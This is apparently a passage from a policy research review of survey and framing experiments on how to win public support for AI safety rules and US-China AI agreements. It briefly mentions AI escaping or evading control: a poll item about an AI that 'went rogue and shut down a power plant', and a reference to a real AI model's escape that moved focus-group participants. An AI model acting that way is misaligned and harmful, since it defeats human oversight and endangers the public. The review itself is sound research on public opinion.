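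YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In 2023, a speaker who warned about the end of humanity could expect about the same reception from both groups. That may no longer be true, although the poll doesn't show how either group would respond to a new message.

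Concern about survival does not make most people want to end AI development, either. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports as its headline finding that Americans want to slow it but not stop it.

### Fearful and hopeful warnings

An experiment in Johanna Roniger's Oxford master's dissertation provides the best evidence that a warning about all humanity can raise support for safety rules. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles, all of which explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused it or it got out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

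All three articles made people rate the risk higher than the control group did. The fearful article had the largest effect and the hopeful one the smallest. In the control group, 2% called the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. The share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's.

Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. All three articles raised support for this. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. The fearful article raised support the most for a six-month pause in some AI development. The fearful and hopeful articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about AI risk.

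Hope did at least as well as fear at building support for regulation, even though it did less to convince people of the danger, perhaps because readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and were more likely to believe that regulation would work. A pause, by contrast, makes most sense to people who are frightened, and readers who have just learned that researchers are making progress may see less need for one. In Roniger's data, people who felt more fear were more supportive of a pause, while those who felt more hope were less supportive.

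These explanations are less certain than the effects. Roniger randomly assigned the articles people read, but not the emotions they felt. Someone already anxious about technology might feel more fear after reading any of the articles and also want more regulation. Roniger also wrote only one article for each emotion, so some other feature of the text could have caused the effects.

With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more, so the hopeful article may be better or slightly worse than the fearful one at winning support for regulation. Roniger has said that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and that the results need checking.

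She also noticed that Republicans saw more risk from AI but were less supportive of regulating it. If that holds up, explaining how a rule would work might win over more Republicans than trying to frighten them further. But none of her articles presented AI as a danger specifically to America, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a national framing would have persuaded Republicans more.

The results may differ from those in 2018 because the studies asked about different policies. Zhang and Dafoe asked about military spending and cooperation with China, while Roniger asked about regulating AI, which is a more obvious response to a warning that AI could get out of control.

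### Is a danger to everyone too abstract?

Some people who take extinction seriously think it is a bad subject for a public campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk about jobs, children and relationships, and use the resulting pressure to win rules that also guard against catastrophe. For example, outrage over a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide could lead to mandatory testing before release, which could later be extended to cover more dangerous abilities.

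Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death and may dismiss a message that everyone will die. They underestimate exponential growth, and therefore how soon AI might become dangerous. They also engage more easily with things that relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The researchers admit that they are borrowing these ideas from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI.

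The data come from two studies. A June 2025 survey covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Across the five countries, 57% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried about their child having a romantic relationship with an AI.

Those figures are high, but they don't show that concrete dangers worry more people. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls, including their own, in which around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI, about the same as for jobs and relationships. These percentages measure only concern, and a concerned person may never sign a petition or write to a politician. Some groups in the survey were both worried about AI and more likely than average to take civic action, but that is a correlation and doesn't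 show that talk of concrete dangers would move them to act.

The second study, the October 2025 test on 1,063 people mentioned earlier, did compare messages, but only in the United States. Respondents saw four of 18 messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked highest on average, followed by messages about children. Existential risk ranked last of the six themes and did badly in almost every demographic group. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

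That middling result is of some interest because weapons of mass destruction are a typical national-security subject, and they ranked above the end of humanity as a call to action in a direct comparison. But the ranking is purely relative. It would look the same whether all six themes raised support for safety rules or none did.

Other polls give the objection more support. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) surveyed 3,008 registered voters and found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Most of that group, 25% of all voters, did not put AI among their two most important issues, and only about 2% of all voters did. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 79% were concerned about technology's effect on children's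 development and 84% about misinformation.

However, Jain's poll is also evidence against the alternative, that concrete dangers are enough to mobilise people. Many Americans expect AI to cause unemployment, but only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues for any reason, including jobs.

### What happens when people read about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction changes people's views. If the topic made people stop paying attention, their views should stay the same. The three randomised experiments included 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw headlines about present harms such as bias, others saw headlines about benefits, and a control group saw none.

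The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, as critics of such talk had feared they would. In the second experiment, people who saw the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result did not replicate in the larger third experiment.

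This counters the claim that people can't take in a danger to all humanity, but it doesn't show that the danger moves them to act. People in every group still considered present harms more likely than catastrophic ones, as Trippenbach and colleagues would expect. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies in one experiment, but their published results are about how people rated the risks. Roniger's experiment remains better evidence of an effect on policy support.

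Longer texts can also shift beliefs. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms, and gave 718 others neutral explanations of how AI works. The alarming articles changed readers' views substantially. Describing AI in human terms made little difference among the neutral explanations. But Hou and colleagues paid participants to read and excluded those who failed a comprehension test, so the results may not apply to voters scrolling on their phones, who have no obligation to read closely.

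The public seems less interested than campaigners in choosing between warnings about severe dangers from AI and warnings about bias and privacy. For *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence* (2025), Elsey and Moss asked people early that year to rate their agreement with statements from −3 to +3. A statement about severe dangers from AI averaged 1.2. One about bias and privacy averaged 1.4, but a version that put those problems ahead of more speculative harms averaged 1.0. Half of the respondents saw each version, so the drop probably comes from the wording. People who agreed with one kind of warning tended to agree with the others too.

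### Making a shared danger concrete

Trippenbach and colleagues compare extinction with subjects like jobs and children, which differ from it in more than concreteness. A campaigner could instead keep the focus on the danger to humanity and describe it more concretely.

Some evidence suggests that describing a risk vividly helps to raise concern about it. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read different stories about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, and the more vivid ones raised it more. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested a tool that helps people imagine a distant problem as part of their own day. It made the risk of losing satellites feel closer, as participants realised how many of their payments and journeys depended on them. But the detail also gave people something to dispute,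 and one participant rejected a 14-month wait for medical care as unrealistic.

A realistic setting can make a danger seem smaller. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), technology students gave plainly stated AI risks an average rating of 3.70, but rated risks within everyday scenarios at 3.10. Their concern about privacy fell from 3.98 to 3.14 when the scenario was a smart home. The study didn't compare randomly assigned messages, and a smart home is a fairly unthreatening setting. An example probably has to be serious as well as familiar to raise concern.

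Toscano and Stone's survey points the same way. They asked whether AI companies should face major penalties in five situations:

| What the AI did | Support for penalties |
|---|---|
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43% |

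Support for penalties was lowest for the most ordinary harm. An AI system out of control, the danger that warnings about humanity usually describe, drew as much support as a terrorist attack or a child's death. Toscano and Stone asked about penalties after the event, which are easier to support than a costly rule beforehand. Still, the answers suggest that the public doesn't care only about harms close to home. An example also mattered more than an enemy to participants in Engagious' dial tests, who were more moved by a real AI model's escape than by famous people's warnings.

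## What do framing experiments on climate, vaccines and trade add?

Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment on AI had about 500 people per message. Researchers have tested patriotic messages about climate change on roughly ten times as many, and messages about sharing COVID-19 vaccines on about 700 each. Climate change and pandemics also resemble AI because no country can deal with them alone. Voters have to decide whether to make sacrifices for measures that work only if other countries, including rivals, do their part. Trade resembles AI less obviously, but trade researchers have run the best experiments on how people react to hearing that China breaks its promises.

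### Patriotic appeals for climate policy

Much of the interest in patriotic climate messages goes back to a 2010 experiment by Feygina, Jost and Goldsmith on 41 students at New York University. All read a passage about how much people's lives depend on the country they live in. Some also read that being pro-environmental protects the American way of life and that it "is patriotic to conserve the country's natural resources."

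The students then answered questions about "system justification", the tendency to see one's society as fair and worth defending. High scorers usually do less for the environment than low scorers, perhaps because they see environmental policy as an attack on how the country works. Feygina and her colleagues reported that the patriotic sentences removed this difference.

The results were weaker than that summary suggests, as Kim, Stanley and colleagues (2024) show in *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*. The patriotic sentences raised intentions to act by an estimated 1.4 points on a nine-point scale among students high in system justification, and lowered them by an estimated 1.0 points among those low in it. Neither change was statistically significant. Because the two nearly cancel out, the average student's intentions hardly changed.

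Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2022 with 567 Americans and added a group that read nothing.

| What people read | Intention to act (1 to 9) | Petitions signed (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Passage with the patriotic sentences | 4.48 | 3.17 |
| Passage without them | 4.67 | 3.28 |
| Nothing | 4.59 | 3.31 |

The patriotic group scored lowest on both measures, although the gaps are small enough to be chance. This time the patriotic sentences did not change how system justification related to people's intentions, but they did seem to affect who signed petitions. Among people high in system justification, an estimated 50% signed most of the petitions after reading the patriotic sentences, compared with 35% after the same passage without them. Among people low in system justification, an estimated 48% did so with the sentences and 61% without. But when Kim and colleagues counted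 each petition, they found a difference only among people with extremely high system justification scores, who are rare.

If the petition result is real and AI messages work the same way, calling safety tests patriotic would win over some defenders of the American system and put off about as many of its critics. A campaigner might accept that if a bill needed Republican votes. But liberals and conservatives did not respond differently to the patriotic sentences in the replication, so the defenders won over may not be Republican voters.

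### Patriotism in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of a patriotic climate message as part of an experiment on 59,440 people in 63 countries, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They randomly assigned each person to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a passage from a novel. The patriotic message described how climate change threatened the way of life in the reader's own country and called for action to protect it.

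According to Kim and colleagues, this message raised belief in climate change by 0.85 points and support for climate policy by 0.74 points, on scales from 0 to 100. It raised the share of people willing to post climate information on social media by 5.8 percentage points. It had no effect on how many pages of a tedious task people completed to have real trees planted. The most effective of the 11 for policy support was writing a letter to a member of a future generation, which raised support by 2.6 points.

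An increase of 0.74 points is less than 1% of the scale. The arms-race warning in the 2018 AI experiment changed answers by about 4% of its scale, but that estimate came from groups a tenth of the size and was much less certain. Climate opinions are probably also harder to move than opinions on AI, because average belief in climate change was already about 86 out of 100, while many people have thought little about AI policy. An AI message could have a larger effect than the climate message only if opinions on AI are as unsettled as they seem.

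Mason, Vlasceanu and Jost (2024) analysed the patriotic message in more detail in *Effects of System-Sanctioned Framing on Climate Awareness and Environmental Action*. Reynolds's (2024) digest of their work, *Here's why we should frame being green as red, white, and blue*, gives much larger effects, including a 7% rise in belief worldwide and 18% in the United States. The worldwide figure can't be an average change on the same scale, because the most effective of all 11 messages raised belief by only 2.3 points. Reynolds also notes that the United States was the only country where the message worked consistently for both liberals and conservatives. A separate reanalysis, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that the message raised policy support only among liberals and made conservatives plant fewer trees.

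An appeal to the sacredness of American nature has done better. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans and measured whether they would support climate action publicly, politically or with money. In one of the most effective, which worked even among Republicans, participants wrote about how Americans were failing to keep the country's natural treasures pure and sacred. The most consistently effective message stressed that acting together works and feels good, and it increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points.

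The message about nature combined national pride with disgust at pollution, so we can't tell how much the pride contributed. It would also be hard to adapt to AI, because AI safety measures don't protect a national landmark like the Grand Canyon. A campaigner could describe childhood or human relationships as sacred and threatened by AI, but that different message would need its own test.

### How far to trust the older experiments

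Other studies from the same period as the New York experiment had conflicting results. Wolsko and colleagues (2016) reported that patriotic moral language made conservatives more favourable to environmental action. Myers and colleagues (2012) found a backlash when they presented climate change as a national-security problem. Bernauer and McGrath (2016) found that it made little difference whether messages warned about climate risks or described the economic, community and health benefits of climate action, but they did not test patriotism.

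Studies that found an effect are easier to publish, so the published record probably exaggerates what frames can do. *Systematic mapping of climate and environmental framing experiments* (Fesenfeld, Beiser-McGrath and colleagues) covers 121 experiments published between 2007 and mid-2020, 92% of which reported a statistically significant main effect. The team also surveyed the researchers behind these experiments, and 50 of the 63 who replied had also found non-significant effects. Only 24 had managed to publish them, usually alongside a significant result. One co-author, Bernauer, is sceptical about framing, but his scepticism can't explain the researchers' replies.

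This is a reason to doubt both the reported backlash and the reported successes. It also makes the large recent experiments more useful, because their researchers published results for every message, including those that had no effect.

Fesenfeld and colleagues also reanalysed ten studies that had found different effects on Democrats and Republicans, and many of the differences did not hold up. A message may appear to work on Republicans when it really works on older or more religious people, who are more likely to be Republicans. A standard analysis that looks only at party would miss this. Studies of whether security language wins Republicans over to AI rules will face the same problem.

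The evidence on security frames for climate policy is thinner than the evidence on patriotism. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a review of health messages, covers six studies of people's intentions to live more sustainably. None found that a health message did better than an environmental message, a national-security message or no message.

AI safety measures also differ from climate policies in who pays. The policies in the 63-country experiment included higher taxes on petrol, gas and coal, which households notice. Companies would pay for most AI tests, so a patriotic message would face less resistance. But opponents of AI rules already use patriotic language, and a voter who hears "America must win" from one side and "safety is patriotic" from the other may ignore both.

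### Americans first, then the rest of the world

Nair and Peyton (2022) found in *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* that people can put their own country first and still want it to help others. They surveyed 5,965 Americans in two separate samples in 2021. In the April survey, 67% wanted the United States to secure enough vaccines for its own people even if developing countries had to wait longer.

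A conjoint experiment in the same survey measured the strength of this preference by asking respondents which of two people should get a vaccine. They were 20 percentage points more likely to choose a person from the United States than one from another country, and the gap was widest for people from China, at 26 points. A high risk of serious illness mattered almost as much as being American. Respondents chose low-risk Americans 52% of the time and high-risk foreigners 49% of the time.

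Respondents in both surveys also chose between international agreements to help the world recover. An agreement that cost each American household $20 was 18 points less likely to be chosen than one that cost $1. Raising the number of participating countries from 20 to 170 increased support by 11 points. In the autumn survey, respondents rejected 60% of the agreements in which America paid the whole bill.

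Respondents also cared where the money went. If the United States paid half of a $50 billion, five-year programme for the countries most at risk, they chose the agreement 62% of the time when the money bought vaccine patents, 60% when it bought vaccines made in America, and 49% when it bought vaccines made abroad. Asked directly how much America should contribute, people who had read no persuasive message gave a median answer of about 30% of the $50 billion needed to vaccinate the world.

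For AI, this suggests that an agreement would be more popular if other countries shared the burden and American firms got some of the work, for example by building the testing equipment. The number of countries may matter less than it did for vaccines, because few countries can build the most advanced AI, and even 170 signatures would do little to reassure people if China didn't sign. The burden would also be harder to picture, since it would mostly be slower progress rather than a bill for each household.

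The choice of enforcer made little difference overall, but more nationalistic respondents were more put off by international enforcers. Republicans preferred monitoring by the American government or an independent commission to monitoring by the United Nations or the World Health Organization. If the same is true of AI, whether conservatives accept a treaty could depend on who monitors compliance.

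### Five arguments for helping

In the autumn survey, Nair and Peyton also randomly assigned 4,214 people to read one of five arguments for American leadership in the recovery, or nothing. They combined three measures of support into one index: the share of the cost people wanted America to pay, whether they would sign a petition for more aid, and how much of a possible $10 bonus they gave to COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme. The table gives effects in standard deviations, and the arguments match the types of appeal only approximately.

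| Argument | Type of appeal | Effect on support |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinating the world costs little and brings large economic gains | National self-interest | 0.16 |
| Low vaccination abroad could produce new variants | Shared threat | 0.12 |
| Poor countries have received very few vaccines | Universal humanity | 0.11 |
| China and Russia are using vaccines to gain influence | National competition | 0.09 |
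| America has led successful efforts against diseases such as AIDS | National achievement | 0.08 |

All five estimates are positive and small. For comparison, Democrats and Republicans who read no argument differed by about one standard deviation. Only the first three effects were statistically significant, and Nair and Peyton recommend the economic argument as the most promising. That is a reasonable choice, but the gap between the best and worst arguments is only 0.08, with a standard error of about 0.04 or 0.05, so the ranking could easily change in another survey.

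The argument about Chinese and Russian influence did about as well as the one about poor countries. Reminding Americans of their rivals did not make them less willing to help the world, and may have made them slightly more willing. Nair and Peyton found no convincing evidence that the effects depended on party or nationalism.

The rivalry argument may have worked because a country can compete for influence by giving away more vaccines than its rivals. But a country that slows down for safety may fall behind in a race to build powerful AI. The vaccine result is more likely to carry over to AI if politicians describe the contest as being over whose safety standards the world adopts, much as Bessent did.

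The economic argument would need believable figures to work for AI. Nair and Peyton were able to compare an estimated $50 billion cost with the gains from renewed growth and trade. An advocate of AI testing can estimate what the tests cost, but would struggle to give an equally convincing estimate of the losses from a catastrophe that the tests might prevent.

### Learning what the other country will do

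People often object to unilateral AI rules by asking whether China will follow them. In a 2019 study of a similar question about climate, researchers asked American and Chinese students and other adults whether their country should sign a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions. They told some participants that the other country would sign, some that it would not, and some nothing about its decision.

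Bad news had a more consistent effect than good news. Learning that the other country would not sign reduced average support among both students and other adults in both countries. Learning that China would sign did not raise support among American students, but it did among other American adults. Learning that the United States would sign did not raise support among Chinese respondents and may have lowered it slightly, though the decrease was not statistically significant.

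The researchers warned that leaders could reduce support for a treaty by ignoring concerns about fairness. In 2012 the United States emitted 20 tons of greenhouse gases per person and China 8, so a Chinese respondent might reasonably have thought that America's signature was overdue and created no obligation for China. Negotiations over AI would not involve a long history of national emissions. But if the United States is ahead in AI when the two countries negotiate, Chinese citizens may suspect that a treaty is meant to preserve its lead.

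Chinese respondents were more willing to reciprocate in a later pair of experiments on the trade war. When the United States cut tariffs first, between 77% and 84% of them approved of China cutting its own, depending on the size of China's cut. When China cut first, between 67% and 72% of Americans approved of the United States doing the same. Approval fell sharply in both countries when the other side gave back less than it had received. The Chinese responses may have differed from those on climate because a tariff cut benefits the other country immediately, while signing a climate treaty is only a promise.

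If people react to AI treaties the same way, a Chinese refusal would reduce American support more than a Chinese signature would raise it. The loss could be greater than it was for climate, because a country that cuts emissions alone still slows global warming a little, while one that pauses AI alone may only let its rival get ahead. Support for rules on testing American AI products should fall less, because those rules protect Americans from American systems whatever China does.

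Some people also object to an agreement that benefits everyone if it benefits a rival more. In August 2018, researchers asked 850 Americans recruited online about lifting import limits, a change that would make both the United States and its trading partner better off. Learning that China would gain more than America lowered support by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. When the other country wasn't named, the drop was 0.29 points and could have been due to chance. An AI treaty would face this objection if it held back the leading country more than the one trying to catch up.

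### Accusing a partner of breaking promises

Accusations of bad faith can reduce support much more than the general messages about climate and vaccines. *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US-China trade* (Schweinberger, 2022) surveyed 4,181 people in the United States and China in November 2020 about signing a new trade agreement. The survey randomly varied whether the partner had a history of keeping its trade promises, a history of breaking them, or no stated history. It also varied whether the partner was an ally, an adversary, an unnamed country, or the other power (China for Americans, the United States for Chinese respondents).

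Americans' average support for an agreement with China was about 1.1 on a scale from −3 to +3 when they read nothing about China's record, and about −0.1 when they read that China had broken its promises. This drop is a fifth of the scale's width and several times the largest effect in the 2018 AI experiment. It occurred even though everyone also read that the partner had pledged to honour the new agreement.

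A bad record reduced support more than a good one increased it in both countries, though the difference was smaller in China. Americans punished an ally that had broken its promises about as severely as China. The effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on hostility to China, and American accusations could presumably also reduce support for an AI agreement with a friendly country.

Schweinberger attributes about 60% of the effect of a partner's good or bad record among Americans, and about 40% among Chinese respondents, to how trustworthy they considered the partner. These shares are less certain than the main result because the survey asked about trust only after people had given their opinion of the agreement, and some may have chosen an answer that justified that opinion.

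An accusation that China had cheated on an AI treaty might have less effect than one about tariffs, because most Americans already doubt that China would comply with AI limits and so wouldn't be very surprised. Strict inspections might also reassure them, whereas Schweinberger's respondents had only the partner's pledge to rely on. But a country can later recover the money it loses when a partner cheats on tariffs. If voters believe that cheating on AI could give China a permanent lead, even a doubtful accusation might turn them against a treaty.

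Accusations about one issue can also reduce support for an agreement on another. In a conjoint experiment in the same survey, Americans chose trade agreements 55% of the time when the partner had kept its military promises and 45% when it had not. Promises about human rights mattered almost as much, while those about culture and the environment made no clear difference. Chinese respondents also penalised partners that had broken military or human-rights promises. An AI treaty could lose support in the same way over a military dispute unrelated to AI. In a real dispute, though, the accused government would deny the charge, whereas Schweinberger's respondents were told as fact that promises had been broken.

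## Does a competitive view of AI make Americans less willing to accept international rules?

In a RAND survey, Americans who worried most about China leading in AI were more likely than others to trust their own government or private firms with the most advanced systems, though this is a correlation. In the same survey, a multinational partnership was one of the more popular choices.

Experiments have provided little evidence on this question so far. In a 2018 experiment, Zhang and Dafoe's pro-nationalist message had no detectable effect on support for cooperating with China. The only later experiments on the question seem to be three pilots with about 40 people each.

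### Whom would Americans trust with advanced AI?

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, analysed another question from RAND's 2025 survey of 2,000 adults on American leadership in AI. RAND asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents saw seven answers in random order and could pick one:

- the US government
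- a foreign government
- private firms
- a public-private partnership
- a multinational partnership
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

More people chose "None of the above" than any other answer. Among the rest, more than half chose one of the two partnerships, while the US government and private firms had moderate support.

The popularity of "none of the above" is a little odd, because 78% of the same people rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 48% gave it a 10. Some people may have chosen "none of the above" because they didn't trust anyone on the list, although Sargent and colleagues treat the answer as having no opinion.

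The majority for partnerships is also not a majority for international management. A public-private partnership could consist entirely of American officials and American companies.

The question was about who should run AI, which is different from who should make the rules. A treaty would normally leave each government in charge of its own companies and require it to enforce the agreed limits. Someone who trusts the US government most could easily support such a treaty. Someone who chose a multinational partnership may have pictured a shared laboratory, or even a group of multinational companies.

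### How worry about China relates to the answers

Sargent and colleagues used a regression, which estimates how each of several factors is related to an answer while holding the others constant. The regression included age, income, sex and three ratings from 0 to 10: how important it is to monitor advanced AI, how important it is for the United States to lead in AI, and how concerned the person would be if China led.

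The regression works with odds, which compare two answers. Suppose that among people with no concern about China, 10 choose the US government for every 40 who choose "none of the above". The odds are 10/40, or 0.25. Sargent and colleagues found that each extra point of concern adds 0.135 to the logarithm of these odds, which is the same as multiplying the odds by about 1.14. The multiplication repeats with every point, so ten points multiply the odds by

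e^(10 × 0.135) = e^1.35 ≈ 3.9.

In the example, the odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.96. Among the most worried people, about 39 choose the US government for every 40 who choose "none of the above".

Few Americans differ by the full ten points, since 72% rated their concern at 6 or more. The odds differ by a factor of about 1.7 between someone at 6 and someone at 10. The estimate is also imprecise, and its significance level implies that the true multiple over ten points could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10.

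For a multinational partnership, each additional point of concern lowers the log-odds by 0.046. A ten-point increase lowers the odds by 37%, but this result is not statistically significant, so the survey can't distinguish a moderate fall from no change.

These odds compare multinational management only with "none of the above", so they don't show that worry about China leaves support for it unchanged. A treaty negotiator would care more about how it compares with the US government. The two coefficients differ by 0.181 per point, so over ten points the odds of choosing the US government rather than a multinational partnership rise about sixfold.

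The published coefficients give rough probabilities for a woman born between 1965 and 1979, with a household income between $50,000 and $100,000, who rates both monitoring and American leadership at 8. If she has no concern about a Chinese lead, she has about a 52% chance of choosing a multinational partnership and a 5% chance of choosing the US government. If her concern is 10, those chances are about 30% and 17%. Even if the insignificant coefficient of −0.046 were set to zero, her chance of choosing the partnership would fall to about 40%, because greater concern makes other answers more attractive to her.

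### Wanting to lead is different from fearing China

People who want America to lead often fear a Chinese lead too, but the correlation between the two ratings was only 0.56, and they relate quite differently to the choice of overseer. The table shows the factor by which the odds of choosing each answer over "none of the above" change when a rating is ten points higher. A figure above 1 means higher odds, and an asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant.

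| Answer | Concern about a Chinese lead | Importance of US leadership | Importance of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 3.9 | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| Private firms | 2.9 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Public-private partnership | 1.6* | 12.2 | 1.3* |
| Multinational partnership | 0.6* | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| Foreign government | 3.1* | 11.2 | 0.02 |
| No oversight necessary | 1.0* | 14.4 | 0.04 |

People who want America to lead are more likely to choose every kind of overseer, including a foreign government, and more likely to say that no oversight is necessary. These answers contradict one another, so the pattern probably means only that these people are more likely to have an opinion about oversight. Someone who cares a lot about who leads in AI has presumably thought about who should oversee it.

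Americans who want the US to lead in AI therefore do not seem to reject international management outright, although wanting to lead is somewhat more strongly associated with choosing the US government. Fear of China differs more clearly between people who choose the national options and those who choose the multinational one.

The last column shows that people who consider monitoring very important are much more likely to choose a multinational partnership. If that relationship is causal, a treaty campaign could build more support for international management by convincing people that advanced AI needs monitoring than by calming their fears about China.

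These relationships may not be causal. Someone who distrusts foreigners in general might both fear a Chinese lead and prefer the US government, and changing her mind about AI competition would not change her distrust. Sargent and colleagues also left political party out of the regression, so party could explain part of the result.

Sargent and colleagues suggest that political leaders may have to address tensions with China before the public will accept governance by institutions outside the United States. This may be true, but one survey is not enough to support it, especially since multinational partnerships were already among the most popular answers.

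### When cooperation means giving up control

*AI Governance* reports a spring 2026 national survey by Fathom, a nonprofit that wants independent experts to have a larger role in overseeing AI. The survey asked people to choose between international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches humans at most mental tasks) and the United States keeping full control of its AI trajectory. More people chose coordination (49%) than control (41%), and Republicans were the only group that favoured control.

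Fathom also asked several versions of a question about slowing AGI development. When it mentioned no trade-off, 83% supported slowing development until people understand the risks better. When it added international coordination to manage the slowdown, respondents split almost evenly. Support dropped further when Fathom said that coordination would mean the United States giving up some control over its own AI decisions.

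These differences come from question wording, and Fathom did not report randomly assigning respondents to the versions. The versions also proposed different things, and a voter could reasonably want America to slow down on its own without giving other countries a say in how.

Other drawbacks had much less effect. When Fathom asked about verifying AI systems "even if it slows innovation", 86% considered it important. Respondents were rating a principle, which is easier than choosing between two policies, so the figures are not directly comparable. But they suggest that Americans object more to losing control than to slower innovation. Most polls on the AI race have covered only speed, but an opponent of a treaty would probably talk about control.

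Fathom concludes that advocates should present trust and accountability as a competitive advantage. That framing could help with domestic rules, but it seems less likely to help with a treaty, where the objection is that foreigners would get a say in American decisions.

### Three very small experiments

A researcher studying how to reduce conflict in AI arms races tried a more dramatic message in the informal 42-person pilot mentioned earlier. About half the participants imagined being the US president. Their advisers told them that a Chinese AI system had begun rapidly improving itself and that China would soon give it control of the military. The advisers unanimously recommended an immediate attack, and 38% of these participants authorised it.

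Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China in the next 100 years.

| Event | No scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI labs and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust pause in AI development by both countries | 13% | 19% |
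| Most AI research moves to a jointly monitored international project | 13% | 20% |

All four averages were higher after the scenario, and a combined test gave a p-value of 0.04. But someone optimistic about inspections is probably optimistic about a pause too, so if the test treated the four answers as separate evidence, it made the result look stronger than it was. The participants were already interested in the subject, and they were predicting what would happen rather than saying what they wanted. A person could expect a near-war to force the two countries to cooperate and still oppose the resulting treaty.

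Two later pilots with American participants did not significantly change attitudes to international cooperation. One, with 40 people, used a similar crisis scenario. The other, with 39, asked people whom they would trust with sole control over superintelligent AI and kept questioning them until most concluded that they would trust no one.

With about 20 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The arms-race-risk message in the 2018 AI experiment and the best argument in Nair and Peyton's vaccine experiment each had an effect of about 0.16 standard deviations. A pilot with 20 people per group would detect such an effect about 8% of the time, barely above the false-positive rate. Detecting it reliably would take about 600 people per group.

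Support also had little room to rise. Agreement that no single country should have sole control over superintelligent AI averaged above 6 on a 1-to-7 scale, and agreement that a joint project would be better than a race averaged between 5.6 and 6.1. The first statement is hard to disagree with, since most people would say the same about almost any powerful technology.

In the crisis pilot, 90% of conservatives authorised the attack, compared with 20% of liberals, a difference large enough to notice even in a tiny sample. Their attitudes to cooperation were similar, though a sample this small could easily hide a moderate difference. Being willing to attack China in an emergency apparently doesn't prevent someone from preferring a joint project beforehand.

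### What the United States and China have agreed

The first official AI talks between the United States and China, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought the prospects were better by May 2026 because China had begun to invest more in safety. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, had developed its own tests for extreme risks. Singer recommended narrow talks about how to test models, without trying to end the wider competition.

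Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments discussed AI during trade consultations in September. Expectations for President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month were low because Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China felt the same way, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that by the end of the visit the two governments had agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

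According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, and the alert channel was for serious incidents. At the September meeting, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

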